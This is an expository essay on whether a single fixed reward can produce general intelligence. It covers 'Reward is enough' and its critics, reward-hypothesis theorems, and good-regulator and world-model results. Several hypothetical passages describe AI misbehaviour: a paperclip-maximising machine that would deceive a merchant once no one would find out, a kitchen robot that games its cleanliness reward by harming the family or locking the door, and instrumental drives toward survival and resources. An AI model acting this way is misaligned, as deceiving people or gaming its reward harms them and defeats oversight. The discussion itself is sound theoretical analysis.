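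Sceptics could avoid this problem if organisms did something that no computation can reproduce. *A third transition in science?* argues that they do, but that we should not expect a formal proof, because it would apparently have to use set theory to show that set theory does not apply. The paper also considers whether the mind is quantum. Jaeger concedes that programs can generate self-producing dynamics, including programs whose operations redefine their own rules, but he replies that current AI does not work this way and that a simulation of an organism would probably always be incomplete. He may be right, but an incomplete simulation could still be good at solving problems. Unlike a simulated stomach, which digests no food, a program that imitates a mathematician can produce a real result, such as a valid proof.

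The origin of a goal probably doesn't affect what an agent can do either. Two identical machines would solve the same problems even if one got its goal from an engineer and the other from a factory fault. Jaeger could reply that an organism's organisation matters, rather than the history of its goals. But then he should object to machines that do not maintain themselves, and an engineer might be able to build a self-maintaining machine and still give it a fixed goal. Having goals of one's own is also not enough for general intelligence, since Jaeger credits bacteria with them.

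Roli and colleagues also deny that algorithms can act from the history of their own internal organisation. A commenter in the forum discussion *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* replies that this sounds like memory, which language models have in the billions of numbers they learn in training. The comparison is too quick, because Roli and colleagues mean a history in which a system has built its own parts. But they would still have to explain which problems a system with ordinary memory could not solve. They accept that AI might one day have powerful and quite general abilities without being a true general intelligence, so their disagreement with their opponents may be more about what to call such an AI than about how well it could perform.

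Others focus on how goals develop. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) objects that Legg and Hutter's definition leaves out agents whose goals take shape only as they interact, without knowing in advance what the others want. People often work out what they want by talking to each other, and any good account of intelligence should allow for this. But an agent with a fixed final goal could form its subgoals in the same way. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, includes the ability to generate goals in a list of 23 candidate requirements but does not examine it in depth. Bakshi counts an ability as a requirement if a system without it would be unable to acquire skills in a significant class of domains, which is a good test. To meet it, a sceptic would have to name a class of problems that a machine cannot solve because someone else assigned its goal.

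### Adding several aims into one number

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object to rewards that consist of one number, though not to rewards that come from outside. They are responding to a paper which claims that maximising a single reward is enough to produce every ability we associate with intelligence. They agree with it about knowledge, learning and imitation, and accept that a scalar reward can lead agents to develop and use a language. But they think the full richness of human language, like social intelligence and the ability to take on new tasks, depends on weighing several aims against each other.

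They argue mathematically that an agent that adds its aims together with fixed weights will never choose certain compromises. Suppose a negotiator can approach a merchant in three ways, and we give each approach two scores from 0 to 10, one for how well it persuades the merchant and one for how much of his trust it keeps.

| Approach | Persuasion, trust | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Smaller value |
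|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard sell | (10, 0) | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| Frank offer | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Friendly chat | (0, 10) | 5 | 3 | 0 |

If persuasion has weight w and trust has weight 1 − w, with w between 0 and 1, the three totals are 10w, 4 and 10(1 − w). Either 10w or 10(1 − w) is always at least 5, so Vamplew and colleagues are right that no weighting would lead an agent to choose the frank offer, which totals 4. Yet the frank offer is a reasonable choice for someone who needs some persuasion and some trust, and no other approach is at least as good on both.

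But a weighted sum is only one way to turn two numbers into one. If the reward is the smaller of the two values, the approaches score 0, 4 and 0, and the frank offer scores highest. This reward is still a scalar, so the example shows that weighted sums cannot capture every trade-off, but not that scalar rewards cannot.

The same reply works against some of the biological evidence that Vamplew and colleagues offer. They argue that the brain has no single reward signal. One region may represent different rewards in something like a common currency, but their relative values keep changing, because food is worth more to a hungry animal and drink is worth more to a thirsty one. Pain also requires an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days. This is good evidence against fixed weights, but a single number can depend on how hungry the animal is, and can fall sharply with pain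 and slowly with hunger. Vamplew and colleagues may well be right, though, that brains do not calculate such a number.

### When one reward can express a goal

Taking the smaller value works when the negotiator makes one choice and knows the result, but time and chance complicate matters. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly which goals an agent can pursue by maximising the expected total of a scalar reward. They treat a goal as a ranking of prospects, where a prospect gives the probability of each possible history and a history is a sequence of observations and actions. The ranking has to meet five conditions:

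- *Completeness.* For any two prospects, it ranks one above the other or treats them as equally good.
- *Transitivity.* If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence.* If A is at least as good as B, this remains true when we replace each of them with the same chance of C.
- *Continuity.* If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
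- *Temporal γ-indifference.* If the same experience t comes before both A and B, the difference in value between them shrinks by a factor γ(t), or stays the same. The factor lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t.

The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. They guarantee that we can give every history h a value u(h) such that better prospects have a higher expected value. We can then define the reward for a new experience t as the amount it adds:

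r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h).

These rewards add up to the value of the whole history, measured from the starting point. The drawback is that whoever calculates the reward may have to remember everything that has happened. The fifth condition removes the need for memory, because it lets us write

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h),

so that the reward r(t) depends only on the latest experience. Bowling and colleagues prove that such a reward exists if and only if the ranking meets all five conditions.

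The negotiator example shows why memory matters. Suppose he gets (10, 0) on Monday and (0, 10) on Tuesday. His totals are (10, 10), so the smaller total is 10. A reward calculated separately for each day would give him 0 twice, and he would earn more with a single frank offer. The fifth condition fails here because (0, 10) and (0, 0) are both worth 0 on their own, but after Monday's (10, 0) they bring the score to 10 and 0, and no factor turns a difference of 0 into a difference of 10. A scalar reward still works if we keep running totals and reward each increase in the smaller one, which gives him 0 on Monday and 10 on Tuesday. This partly concedes the point to Vamplew and colleagues, because something still has to track persuasion and trust separately even though the reward is one number.

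Failures of the first four conditions are more serious, because they cannot be repaired by adding memory. Suppose the two values are benefits to two people, and we want to maximise the smaller of their average benefits. The outcomes (10, 0) and (0, 10) are equally bad, since each leaves someone with nothing. Tossing a coin to choose between them gives each person 5 on average, so it seems better than either outcome. This preference violates independence, and rewards cannot reproduce it, because the average reward from the coin toss cannot exceed the rewards for both outcomes. Bowling and colleagues find the same kind of failure when an agent has to maximise one reward while keeping the average of another above some limit.

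Absolute priorities violate continuity. Suppose a negotiator would never accept any risk of breaking a promise to make a sale. Her first choice is to keep her promise and make the sale, her second is to keep her promise and lose the sale, and her last is to break her promise. Continuity requires some gamble between the best and worst outcomes to be exactly as good as the middle one. But for her, any gamble that might end in a broken promise is worse than losing the sale, so no such gamble exists. A designer could impose a huge penalty for breaking promises, but the agent would still take the risk if it were small enough. Completeness can also fail if values such as justice and mercy sometimes cannot be compared.

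Scalar rewards cannot express every goal. Bowling and colleagues cite a proof that vector rewards can express strictly more goals, although each of the extra goals violates at least one of the conditions. To show that this limits breadth, a sceptic would need to identify an ability that an agent can acquire only by pursuing one of these goals, and Vamplew and colleagues do not identify one. The paperclip machine could learn to obey an absolute rule against breaking promises if its customers insisted on the rule and checked that it complied, although obeying the rule would not be its final goal.

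### Adapting when goals change

Vamplew and colleagues also argue that a vector reward makes an agent more flexible. The agent can learn how each option affects each objective, including objectives that currently matter little, so it can adapt almost immediately if priorities change. They say an agent that has only ever observed one number has no basis for adapting.

In the negotiation example, an agent that used equal weights and remembered only its scores would know that the three approaches earned 5, 4 and 5. If its employer then asked it to make the smaller of the two values as large as possible, it would have to try all three again. An agent that remembered the pairs could switch to the frank offer at once. This is an advantage for engineers who expect to change a system's priorities.

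The advantage covers only objectives already on the list. If the employer starts to care about how long negotiations take, an agent that recorded only persuasion and trust has no advantage. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that when designers identify a new objective, they may have to change the system itself. The agent with a scalar reward is also not as badly off as they suggest, because it observes more than its reward. If it remembers how the merchant reacted to each approach and someone tells it the new standard, it can compare the approaches by that standard. It needs to know what its actions do, whether or not it learns this from separate rewards.

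An agent can face new tasks without any change in its final goal. If the paperclip machine's customers start wanting staples, it has a new problem to solve for the same reason as before. A vector reward may help it learn the new task faster, but the argument does not show that it needs one to learn the task at all.

### Persuasion and trust

People use language to inform each other, but also to strengthen friendships, show emotion, persuade and mislead. These purposes can conflict, as when a speaker wants to persuade someone to do something without losing their trust. Vamplew and colleagues argue that such sophisticated language can emerge only in an agent whose aims go beyond a particular reward, and so is far more likely to come from pursuing several objectives.

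A single goal can also give an agent reason to balance persuasion and trust. Suppose the paperclip machine can deceive a steel merchant and get enough steel for 1,000 paperclips, after which he will never deal with it again. If it is honest, it will get enough for 400 paperclips a month for a year, or 4,800 in total. A machine that cares only about paperclips will be honest. It will also have reason to notice when the merchant is offended, to apologise and to avoid pressing him too hard. Persuasion and trust are both subgoals, and the machine can compare them by the number of paperclips each is likely to bring.

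Unlike someone who valued trust for its own sake, the machine would deceive him in December if there were no more deals to come and nobody else would find out. This is a good reason not to rely on its word, but it does not show that its command of language is poor, since a lie can take as much skill as an honest offer.

A better version of the argument concerns learning. If a careless remark loses the machine a contract six months later, the machine can learn very little from the loss about which remark was to blame. An additional reward for keeping the merchant's trust would give it quicker feedback. Vamplew and colleagues give the example of taste, which lets animals learn at once that a food is worth eating although its benefits come much later. They accept that an agent with a scalar reward might develop such internal rewards itself and so learn to balance several aims. But they object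 that it would have to modify its own internal structure, and they think it more practical for designers to supply the separate rewards. This may be good engineering advice, but it is much weaker than the claim that a scalar reward cannot produce sophisticated language. Training already modifies a system's internal structure, though whether it would produce these internal rewards is an open question.

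## The view that one reward in a rich world is enough

Vamplew and colleagues were replying to *Reward is enough*, in which Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) defend a single objective. They propose that we can understand intelligence and all its associated abilities as ways of getting as much reward as possible from an environment. Researchers had often given each ability its own objective, such as labelling pictures for perception or parsing sentences for language. Silver and colleagues think that one simple reward could produce these abilities together if the world is complicated enough.

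### How one reward could require many abilities

Suppose a squirrel's only reward is relief from hunger. It has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose and remember hiding places, and mislead other squirrels that might steal the nuts. A kitchen robot whose only reward is cleanliness has to tell clean utensils from dirty ones. It also has to follow conversations well enough to predict messes, and encourage young children to make less mess.

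In both cases, most of the variety comes from the environment. Nuts differ in size and shape and may lie under leaves or snow, and the squirrel ages and sometimes gets hurt. If its reward were survival time instead, it would still need most of the same abilities. Silver and colleagues even consider an agent that resembles the paperclip machine but collects round pebbles, with a reward of 1 for each. To collect as many as possible, it might have to learn how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help, quarry stone and set up a company.

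Legg and Hutter's measure adds up an agent's performance over many environments, each with its own reward. Silver and colleagues think one environment is enough if it is as rich as the natural world. An early human might be born in the Arctic or in Africa, take up hunting or farming, go blind, or live through a war or a plague of locusts. Nobody could be born with the knowledge needed for all these lives, so doing well in such a world requires the ability to learn.

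The main example in *Reward is Enough* is AlphaZero. Its reward in Go is 0 until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. From this reward it learned openings and tactics, which earlier researchers had treated as separate problems, and how to balance attack and defence, which nobody had satisfactorily formalised. The same method worked for chess. This is good evidence that one reward can bring many skills together, but they were all board-game skills. A lecturer at McGill University, whose slides have the same title as the paper, suggests that "Interaction + Goals are enough" might be a better title, and remarks that most environments used in reinforcement learning research are definitely not rich enough.

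The proposal differs from the older "reward hypothesis", which is that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising a single number that we receive from the world. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and one of the paper's four authors, states the hypothesis this way in an AIhub interview, *What is AI?* (2021). It concerns what rewards can express, and Bowling and colleagues worked out when it holds. *Reward is enough* makes a claim about what an agent would learn by pursuing any one reward. Either claim could be true without the other. An agent rewarded for collecting pebbles might become generally intelligent even if no reward can express an absolute rule against breaking promises. It is also possible that rewards could express every goal but that pursuing each of them would produce only a specialist.

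Silver and colleagues predict that an agent would learn grammar when its reward is for something else, such as food. They distinguish this from the trivial claim that a designer can get almost any behaviour by rewarding it directly, for example by rewarding an agent for every grammatical sentence.

### Language as a way of getting food and safety

Next-token prediction is also a single objective, and Silver and colleagues credit it with great progress on grammar, word meaning, summarising and dialogue. But they think it may not be enough by itself to supply four other aspects of language:

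- *Perception and action.* Two people carrying an awkward object talk about what they can see and feel, and they gesture as well as speak.
- *Purpose.* Words have effects on listeners, so a salesperson learns which words sell and a politician learns which ones win votes.
- *Situation.* A miner needs to talk about whether rocks are stable, and a farmer about whether soil is fertile. Talking also takes time away from work.
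- *Novelty.* People may have to work out what to say about a new disease or a rival's new grievance, which no collection of text covers.

They argue that pursuing reward would produce all four. An agent that understands a shout of "danger" can avoid harm, and one that can tell a dog to "fetch" can get an object without walking over to it. If food is hard to find, an agent may need to follow complicated directions to it, give instructions for growing it, bargain for it and build relationships that make later bargaining easier.

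This convincingly explains why an agent would choose words for their effects. It also suggests that an agent that cares only about its own safety has reason to understand warnings, but has reason to give them only if it needs the others alive or expects them to warn it in return.

The account is less convincing about how the agent would first learn to talk. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are 10^30 possible strings of ten words, and hardly any would get the agent a meal, so it could not find the useful ones by trying strings at random. Silver and colleagues do not expect it to, since they think an agent seeking reward would also learn by watching others, as a baby watches its mother. That requires an environment with people who already speak.

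Vacslav Glukhov, an AI researcher at JPMorgan Chase, argues in *Reward is not enough* that this account explains only the most primitive uses of language. He borrows the image of literature being born when a boy cried wolf and there was no wolf. Inventing stories can leave the inventor much worse off and bring no obvious reward. Glukhov expects the reply that stories hold a group together, and answers that this reply gives each use of language its own special reward. That does not follow, because holding a group together could be a subgoal, just as remembering where the nuts are is a subgoal for the squirrel.

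He is more convincing about abilities that nobody rewards. A pebble collector would have reason to write novels if the people around it would trade pebbles for them, but not if nobody around it read. *Reward is enough* can support at most the claim that an agent will learn as much language as its world makes worth having.

### Why most goals make knowledge useful

Bostrom reaches a related conclusion by starting with an agent that is already intelligent. Under his orthogonality thesis, such an agent could have almost any final goal. He also argues that some subgoals help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them, which he calls "instrumental convergence". These subgoals include survival, resources, and better technology, knowledge and reasoning.

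The standard way to calculate what a piece of information is worth shows why knowledge is on the list:

value of information = E[U | best choice with it] − E[U | best choice without it].

Here U is whatever the agent wants more of, and E is the expected amount. Suppose the paperclip machine can buy one of two mines. One contains enough ore for 1,000 paperclips and the other is empty, but the machine does not know which is which. If it guesses, it can expect 500 paperclips. If it pays for a reliable survey first, it will get 1,000, so the survey is worth up to 500 paperclips. A machine that wanted pebbles could do the same calculation.

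In this model, information never has negative value, because the agent can ignore it. But it has no value if it would not change any decision. Bostrom sees no general reason to expect agents to seek knowledge that is useless to them. Learning also takes time and effort, and an agent with access to reliable experts may need little knowledge of its own. A rich world can therefore make some skills unnecessary. The paperclip machine might never study geology if it could hire a geologist, although it would still need to explain what it wanted and understand the answer.

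Bostrom's argument makes it unlikely that a narrow final goal would keep an intelligent agent's knowledge narrow. But it assumes the agent is already intelligent enough to see why a survey would be useful. *Reward is enough* also needs a way for an agent that starts out knowing very little to become that intelligent.

### How an agent could set its own subproblems

A reward that comes rarely gives an agent little to learn from. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, asked in 2025 how an AI could pursue something like a business that pays off after ten years, Sutton answered that it could learn a "value function", an estimate of how much reward is still to come. Leaving aside any discount for delay, the agent learns from the difference

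δ = r + V(new situation) − V(old situation),

where V is the estimate and r is the reward the agent has just received. In chess, taking an opponent's piece earns no reward, but it raises the estimate, and this rise immediately reinforces the move.

The same method might help with the careless remark that loses the paperclip machine a contract six months later. Suppose the machine expects 4,800 paperclips from a merchant, and its estimate drops to 3,000 when he takes offence. Then r is 0 and δ is −1,800, so the machine can learn from the remark at once, without an additional reward for trust. However, it must notice that he is offended, and it must have learned from earlier lost contracts that offended merchants stop selling.

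An agent can also learn whole skills. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, list "options" among the older ideas in reinforcement learning that let agents reason over longer periods and divide a task into subgoals. An option is a way of behaving plus a rule for when to stop, such as walking to a door and stopping there. An agent that has learned options can plan a journey as a series of doors and streets instead of single steps.

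To learn an option, the agent needs a way to score its attempts. Suppose the paperclip machine sets itself the subproblem of getting a meeting with a merchant, with a bonus of 200 for success. Either a polite letter or a lavish gift would get the meeting, but the letter uses up the equivalent of 10 paperclips and the gift uses up 500. If only the bonus counts, both score 200, and the machine might get into the habit of sending gifts. A subtask that respects the original reward also counts paperclips gained or lost along the way, so the letter scores 190 and the gift scores −300. The agent can then practise getting meetings as a separate skill while still taking the original reward into account.

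Either the agent or its designers must still decide which subproblems are worth setting. If the designers decide, much of the agent's breadth comes from them. If the agent decides, perhaps by noticing which events tend to raise its estimates, it can invent, revise and abandon aims much as Deutsch wants, except that it cannot change its overall reward. Silver and colleagues leave open how a practical agent should learn to maximise its reward.

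### What a perfect maximiser needs and what a learner finds

*Reward is enough* claims that in a rich world, the behaviour that earns the most reward must involve many abilities. Silver and colleagues also conjecture that powerful learning agents will in practice acquire those abilities. They give no guarantee of how much experience this would take, and accept that learning fails in some artificial environments. Sutton told AIhub that reward is enough "for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution".

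Even the claim about the best behaviour holds only if the agent has no easy shortcut to its reward. Glukhov points out that the kitchen robot could maximise cleanliness by getting rid of the utensils, the pets, the children and their parents. This is a serious objection to building the robot, but the robot would need broad abilities to overcome a family's resistance. A milder shortcut is a stronger objection to the hypothesis. If the robot can clean the kitchen once and lock the door, it has no need to talk to anyone. A human inspector might give a locked kitchen a low score, but this would support Glukhov's point that an intelligent human has to supply constraints from outside. The pebble reward is less vulnerable to shortcuts because there are always more pebbles to collect.

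Even when there is no perfect shortcut, the robot may never learn to talk, which is a further difficulty for the claim about learning. Suppose perfect behaviour would earn it 100 points a day, and tidying in silence earns 95. To get the other five, it has to talk to the children, but while it is learning how, it annoys them and earns only 90. A perfect maximiser would talk, but a learner that makes small changes and keeps only those that immediately help would stay silent forever. Curiosity might get it through the period of lower reward, and Sutton told Patel that the reward should include a component for understanding the environment better. The total would still be one number, but it would no longer be a reward for cleanliness alone.

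Sutton also admits that no current method is good at getting an agent to apply what it learns in one situation to others. He told Patel that when systems do generalise well, it is because researchers kept adjusting them until they did. New training also often damages what a system has already learned. If he is right, the failures of today's learners do not show that one reward is insufficient, since better methods might succeed with the same reward. But the claim about learning then depends on methods that nobody has yet found.

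Some of Glukhov's other objections concern what an agent must have from the start. For example, a robot cannot sensibly learn by trial and error that it must not kill. Silver and colleagues accept something similar about a newborn gazelle, which may have to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn. They allow such knowledge to come from evolution or designers, so reward can be "enough" in their sense even if the agent starts with some built-in knowledge.

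Glukhov also argues that maximising a reward can improve things but cannot invent them. His example is sending a message N times so that the receiver can correct errors. The best N is the one that maximises

R(N) = −αf^N − βN,

where f is roughly the chance of an error in one transmission, and α and β set the costs of errors and of repetition. If f is 0.1, α is 1,000 and β is 1, then two, three and four repetitions score −12, −4 and −4.1, so three is best. But no choice of N leads to a block code, which adds a short summary to each block of data so that the receiver can repair damage much more cheaply. Glukhov concludes that no agent trained on a single reward could re-create block codes, however complex the agent was.

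The example shows only that an agent cannot find a block code if all it can adjust is N. An agent that could try any program for encoding messages would have block codes among its options, and they would score better. It might never find one, but the cause would be its search rather than its single reward. AlphaZero is modest evidence against Glukhov, since it learned from wins and losses alone and, according to Silver and Sutton, discovered new strategies that changed how people play chess and Go.

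Glukhov adds that people do not seem to maximise a reward. The typical innovator can expect to gain little or even lose by innovating, and many criminals would earn more over a lifetime by legal means. These cases are evidence against the idea that all natural intelligence serves a single reward, unless we define the reward as whatever people turn out to pursue, which would make the idea untestable. They leave open whether a single reward could produce intelligence, since there may be more than one way to produce it.

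### Having a goal and imitating people

Unlike Deutsch, who thinks a fixed goal prevents general intelligence, Sutton thinks intelligence requires a goal. He told Patel that having a goal is "the essence of intelligence", and that language models do not have one because they only mimic people. In his view, they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen, and they do not change when something unexpected happens. When Patel suggested that next-token prediction is their goal, Sutton replied that it is not a substantive one, because predicting text does not influence what text comes next.

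That describes the first stage of training better than the later ones. When Patel brought up models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton agreed that a system can have the goal of finding a proof. He said that mathematics is different because it is more like computation, whereas an agent has to learn about the physical world from the consequences of its actions. So his complaint is more that language models do not keep learning from what they do than that they cannot have goals. In Sequoia's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he estimates that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, which would be a high estimate for systems with no goals at all.

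Sutton also doubts that imitation matters much in nature. He said that nobody shows a baby how to move its eyes, and that squirrels do not go to school. Patel answered with the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's example of seal hunting in the Arctic. Nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal and prepare it safely, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted this but called imitation a small addition to trial and error, and described language as a "small veneer" on what we share with other animals. Even if that is true of intelligence in general, half of the present dispute is about language, which squirrels don't have. Henrich's example suggests that a world rich enough to produce human abilities has to contain other people's knowledge as well as a physical environment.

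### Whether the reward still has to be fixed

Silver and Sutton still say that one reward, pursued very effectively, may be enough for broadly capable intelligence. But an agent rewarded only for collecting pebbles would make a poor assistant, so they suggest using a neural network to calculate the reward from what the user wants and what happens in the world. The reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps if the user wants to get fitter, or on exam results if the user wants to learn Spanish. The user's satisfaction would then be used to adjust the network, so the reward could change while the agent was learning.

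The reward is still a single number, but it is no longer fixed. In a footnote, Silver and Sutton observe that we could treat the user's feedback as one overall reward and the adjustable reward as a means of maximising it. The overall objective would then still be fixed. This would not satisfy Deutsch, because the agent could change how it pleases the user but could not reconsider whether pleasing the user is worth doing. Silver and Sutton want an adjustable reward so that people can steer the agent, and they do not concede that a fixed one would make it less intelligent.

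They also allow an agent to start from human knowledge. AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program, first learned from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning. Silver's next project is more radical. He left Google DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence (Kahn, 2026, *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves to found his own AI*). Sovereign AI (2026), one of its backers, describes the aim as agents that discover new knowledge for themselves. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin, two of its investors, summarises the plan as "No pre-training. No imitation." Index Ventures' *The Superlearner* adds the hope that the system will eventually rediscover language.

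These are investors' descriptions of a plan, and they cover where the system's knowledge will come from, not whether its reward will stay fixed. If such a system learned language without any human text, that would support *Reward is enough* far better than a language model can. But the system would need others to talk to, and unless they already spoke a human language, it would have no reason to invent one that we could understand.

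## How much of the world one goal forces an agent to model

Several theorems address whether an agent that does well at one goal must have a world model, meaning information inside the agent from which someone could predict the effects of actions. If it must, and if that information would also serve other goals, a fixed goal need not keep the agent ignorant. Whether the agent must have a world model depends less on how many goals it has than on how much of the world affects its success.

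### Three bits to remember

Suppose an agent sees three bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and then a screen hides them. Later it has to answer 0 or 1. We could set its goal in three ways:

- *First-bit reward.* The agent earns 1 for matching the first bit. It needs to remember one bit and can forget the others.
- *Goal chosen later.* Once the screen is down, someone tells the agent which of three goals to pursue: matching the first, the second or the third bit. It needs to remember all three.
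- *Named-bit reward.* The reward never changes. A light comes on after the screen is down and names one of the bits, and the agent earns 1 for matching that bit. It again needs to remember all three.

The named-bit reward requires the agent to remember all three bits. If its memory were in the same state after 101 as after 100, it could not answer correctly in both cases when the light then indicated the third bit. A perfect agent therefore needs a different memory state for each of the eight combinations.

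An agent with the named-bit reward has one fixed goal, expressed as one number, but it has to remember as much as an agent that might receive any of three goals. The variety comes from the light, which is part of the world. The light could be considered a disguised list of goals, but customers' questions play much the same role in ordinary business. If customers might ask the paperclip machine tomorrow about prices, delivery dates or grades of steel, it is useful for the machine to remember all three today, although none of them is its goal.

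The incentive to remember can still be weak. If the light indicates the third bit only once in 100 trials, an agent that forgets this bit and guesses will earn 99.5 percent of the maximum reward on average.

### The good regulator theorem

The best-known attempt to prove that success requires a model comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, consider a system, such as the aircraft around an airport, and a regulator, such as the control tower. The system's state and the regulator's action together determine an outcome Z. The regulator succeeds if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible:

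H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), summed over every possible outcome z.

Entropy measures unpredictability. With logarithms to base 2, it is 0 if the same outcome always occurs and 1 if two outcomes are equally likely.

Suppose the regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another when the system is in the same state, and the two actions lead to different outcomes. It could lower the entropy of the outcomes by choosing the action that leads to the more common outcome more often. A regulator that minimises this entropy therefore never mixes such actions. It might still alternate between actions that lead to the same outcome, but this is needless complexity. The simplest of the best regulators always takes the same action in the same state, so its actions are a function of the system's states. Conant and Ashby count such a function as a model, and they conclude that a brain must learn by forming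 models of its environment if it is to be successful and efficient at keeping its owner alive.

The theorem proves much less than this. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some equally successful regulators are not models, although these are unnecessarily complex. The function from states to actions can also be trivial, assigning the same action to every state. If doing nothing always leads to the same outcome, a regulator that does nothing meets the definition. Low entropy does not mean a good outcome, so a heating system that froze the pipes every night would count as a perfect regulator. And because the regulator can respond to the system's exact state, it doesn't need to remember or infer anything.

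A commenter on *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* objects that a thermostat regulates a room's temperature without modelling or learning anything. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) try to accommodate such cases in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. They call an agent a good regulator if, given a suitable starting point, it stays within a chosen set of good states, such as a room temperature between 19 and 25 degrees. They prove that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as it receives signals. But these beliefs are partly a product of the observer's interpretation and may be trivial. Even a thermostat can have a model in this sense, so having one doesn't show that an agent has broad knowledge.

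### How later demands can force a full model

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) repairs the theorem in stages. He first lets the regulator see only some evidence X about the system's state S, and changes its goal from low entropy to high expected utility, so that it matters whether outcomes are good. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* explains that an optimal regulator with no needless randomness then behaves as if it had calculated P(S | X), the probability of each state given the evidence. If two pieces of evidence imply the same probabilities, it acts the same way on both.

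The regulator may also act the same way when the probabilities differ. An agent with the first-bit reward gives the same answer after 101 as after 100, although the two are evidence of different states. So this repair does not force the regulator to keep everything it could know.

Wentworth's further repair adds a memory M and a later signal Y. The regulator sees X, stores M, then receives Y and chooses its action using only M and Y. The repair assumes that whenever two values of X imply different probabilities for the system's state S, different actions are best for some possible Y. M must then distinguish the two values, for the same reason that an agent with the named-bit reward must distinguish 101 from 100. An M that allows the best possible action after every Y therefore contains all the information in P(S | X). If it contains nothing unnecessary, it is equivalent to P(S | X).

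The memory is a bottleneck because the regulator must choose what to keep before it learns what it will need. The signal Y could be a new goal, but it could also be a change in the weather or a question from a customer. Conversation supplies many such signals, since a merchant can bring up anything either side said earlier. An agent that needs to talk to people to reach its one goal may therefore have reason to remember far more than the goal itself suggests.

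Wentworth's condition is demanding because everything the agent could know about the system has to affect the best choice after at least one signal. If the light never indicates the third bit, the condition fails and the agent can safely forget that bit.

### Agents that can achieve many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a stronger result about agents that can carry out long tasks. Their paper, *General agents contain world models*, appeared at the machine learning conference ICML as *General agents need world models*. They describe the world by the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, and they assume these probabilities do not change over time. They also assume that the world has finitely many states and at least two possible actions, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the current state exactly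 and does not randomise its actions.

A goal in their sense is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent takes a goal as an input, much as a person takes an instruction. Richens and colleagues assume that for every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They prove that someone who observes only which actions the agent chooses for which goals can then estimate every P with an error of at most

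√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If P is 0.5 and the agent is perfect at goals of depth up to 101, the error is at most about 0.07. If the agent's chance of success may be as low as half the best possible, this limit rises only to 0.1. Greater depth lowers the limit, to about 0.007 for a perfect agent at depth 10,001. Even an agent that often fails must contain an accurate model if it is competent at sufficiently long tasks.

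The proof treats the agent's choices as bets. Suppose a merchant accepts a certain offer with probability 0.3, independently each time. We ask the paperclip machine to make the offer ten times and to use its first action to bet on either at most k acceptances or more than k. It succeeds if the bet is correct. When k is 2, the machine should bet on more than 2, which has a 62 percent chance. When k is 3, it should bet on at most 3, which has a 65 percent chance. An observer who sees a perfect agent switch its bet between k = 2 and k = 3 can infer that the probability of acceptance is between about 0.26 and 0.36, and a longer series of offers narrows this range.

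If the machine can win bets of this kind for every k, its choices already contain the information, even if it was never trained to predict.

Short-sighted agents are an exception. Richens and colleagues consider an agent that is perfect at goals it has to achieve in the next step but may be useless at anything longer. They prove that its choices put no limits on any of the probabilities. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. It could know that a polite letter is more likely to get a meeting than a lavish gift without knowing whether letters work 90 percent of the time or 9 percent.

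This theorem starts from agents that can pursue many goals, and it does not show that one goal would have the same effect. But we can combine the many goals into one, as the named-bit reward does. Suppose the paperclip machine receives a paperclip each time it achieves a goal that a customer names, and customers might name any of the goals in the theorem. To maximise its paperclips, the machine has to be as good as possible at all of them, so it must contain the same model of the world, even though its final goal is still paperclips.

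Richens and colleagues also tested their method in a small, randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. They gave the agent varying amounts of experience, gathered by acting at random. The agent failed completely at some goals no matter how much experience it had, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The probabilities they recovered were still accurate on average, and the error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of the goals the agent had mastered.

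In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise and to agents that see only part of their world. For agents that randomise, the proof requires δ to be below one half, and the estimates become less accurate.

### How much the best policy for one reward reveals

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, ask directly about an agent with a single reward. A policy here is a table with one action for each state. If the world has n states and the agent has m actions, there are m^n possible policies. Harwood and colleagues imagine an observer who initially knows nothing about the world and considers every set of transition probabilities equally likely. They prove that when the observer learns which policy is best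 for a known reward, the observer gains exactly

n log₂ m bits of information about the world.

The reward can be anything that depends only on the state and is not the same in every state. The result holds for total reward over a limited time, discounted reward and long-run average reward, except when the agent acts only once and never starts in certain states.

The proof relies on symmetry. If we swap the effects of two actions in some state, we get another possible world, in which the best policy swaps those actions too. Each policy is therefore best in an equal share of the possible worlds. Ties between policies are so rare that they do not affect the calculation. Learning the best policy narrows the possibilities to one part in m^n, which provides n log₂ m bits of information.

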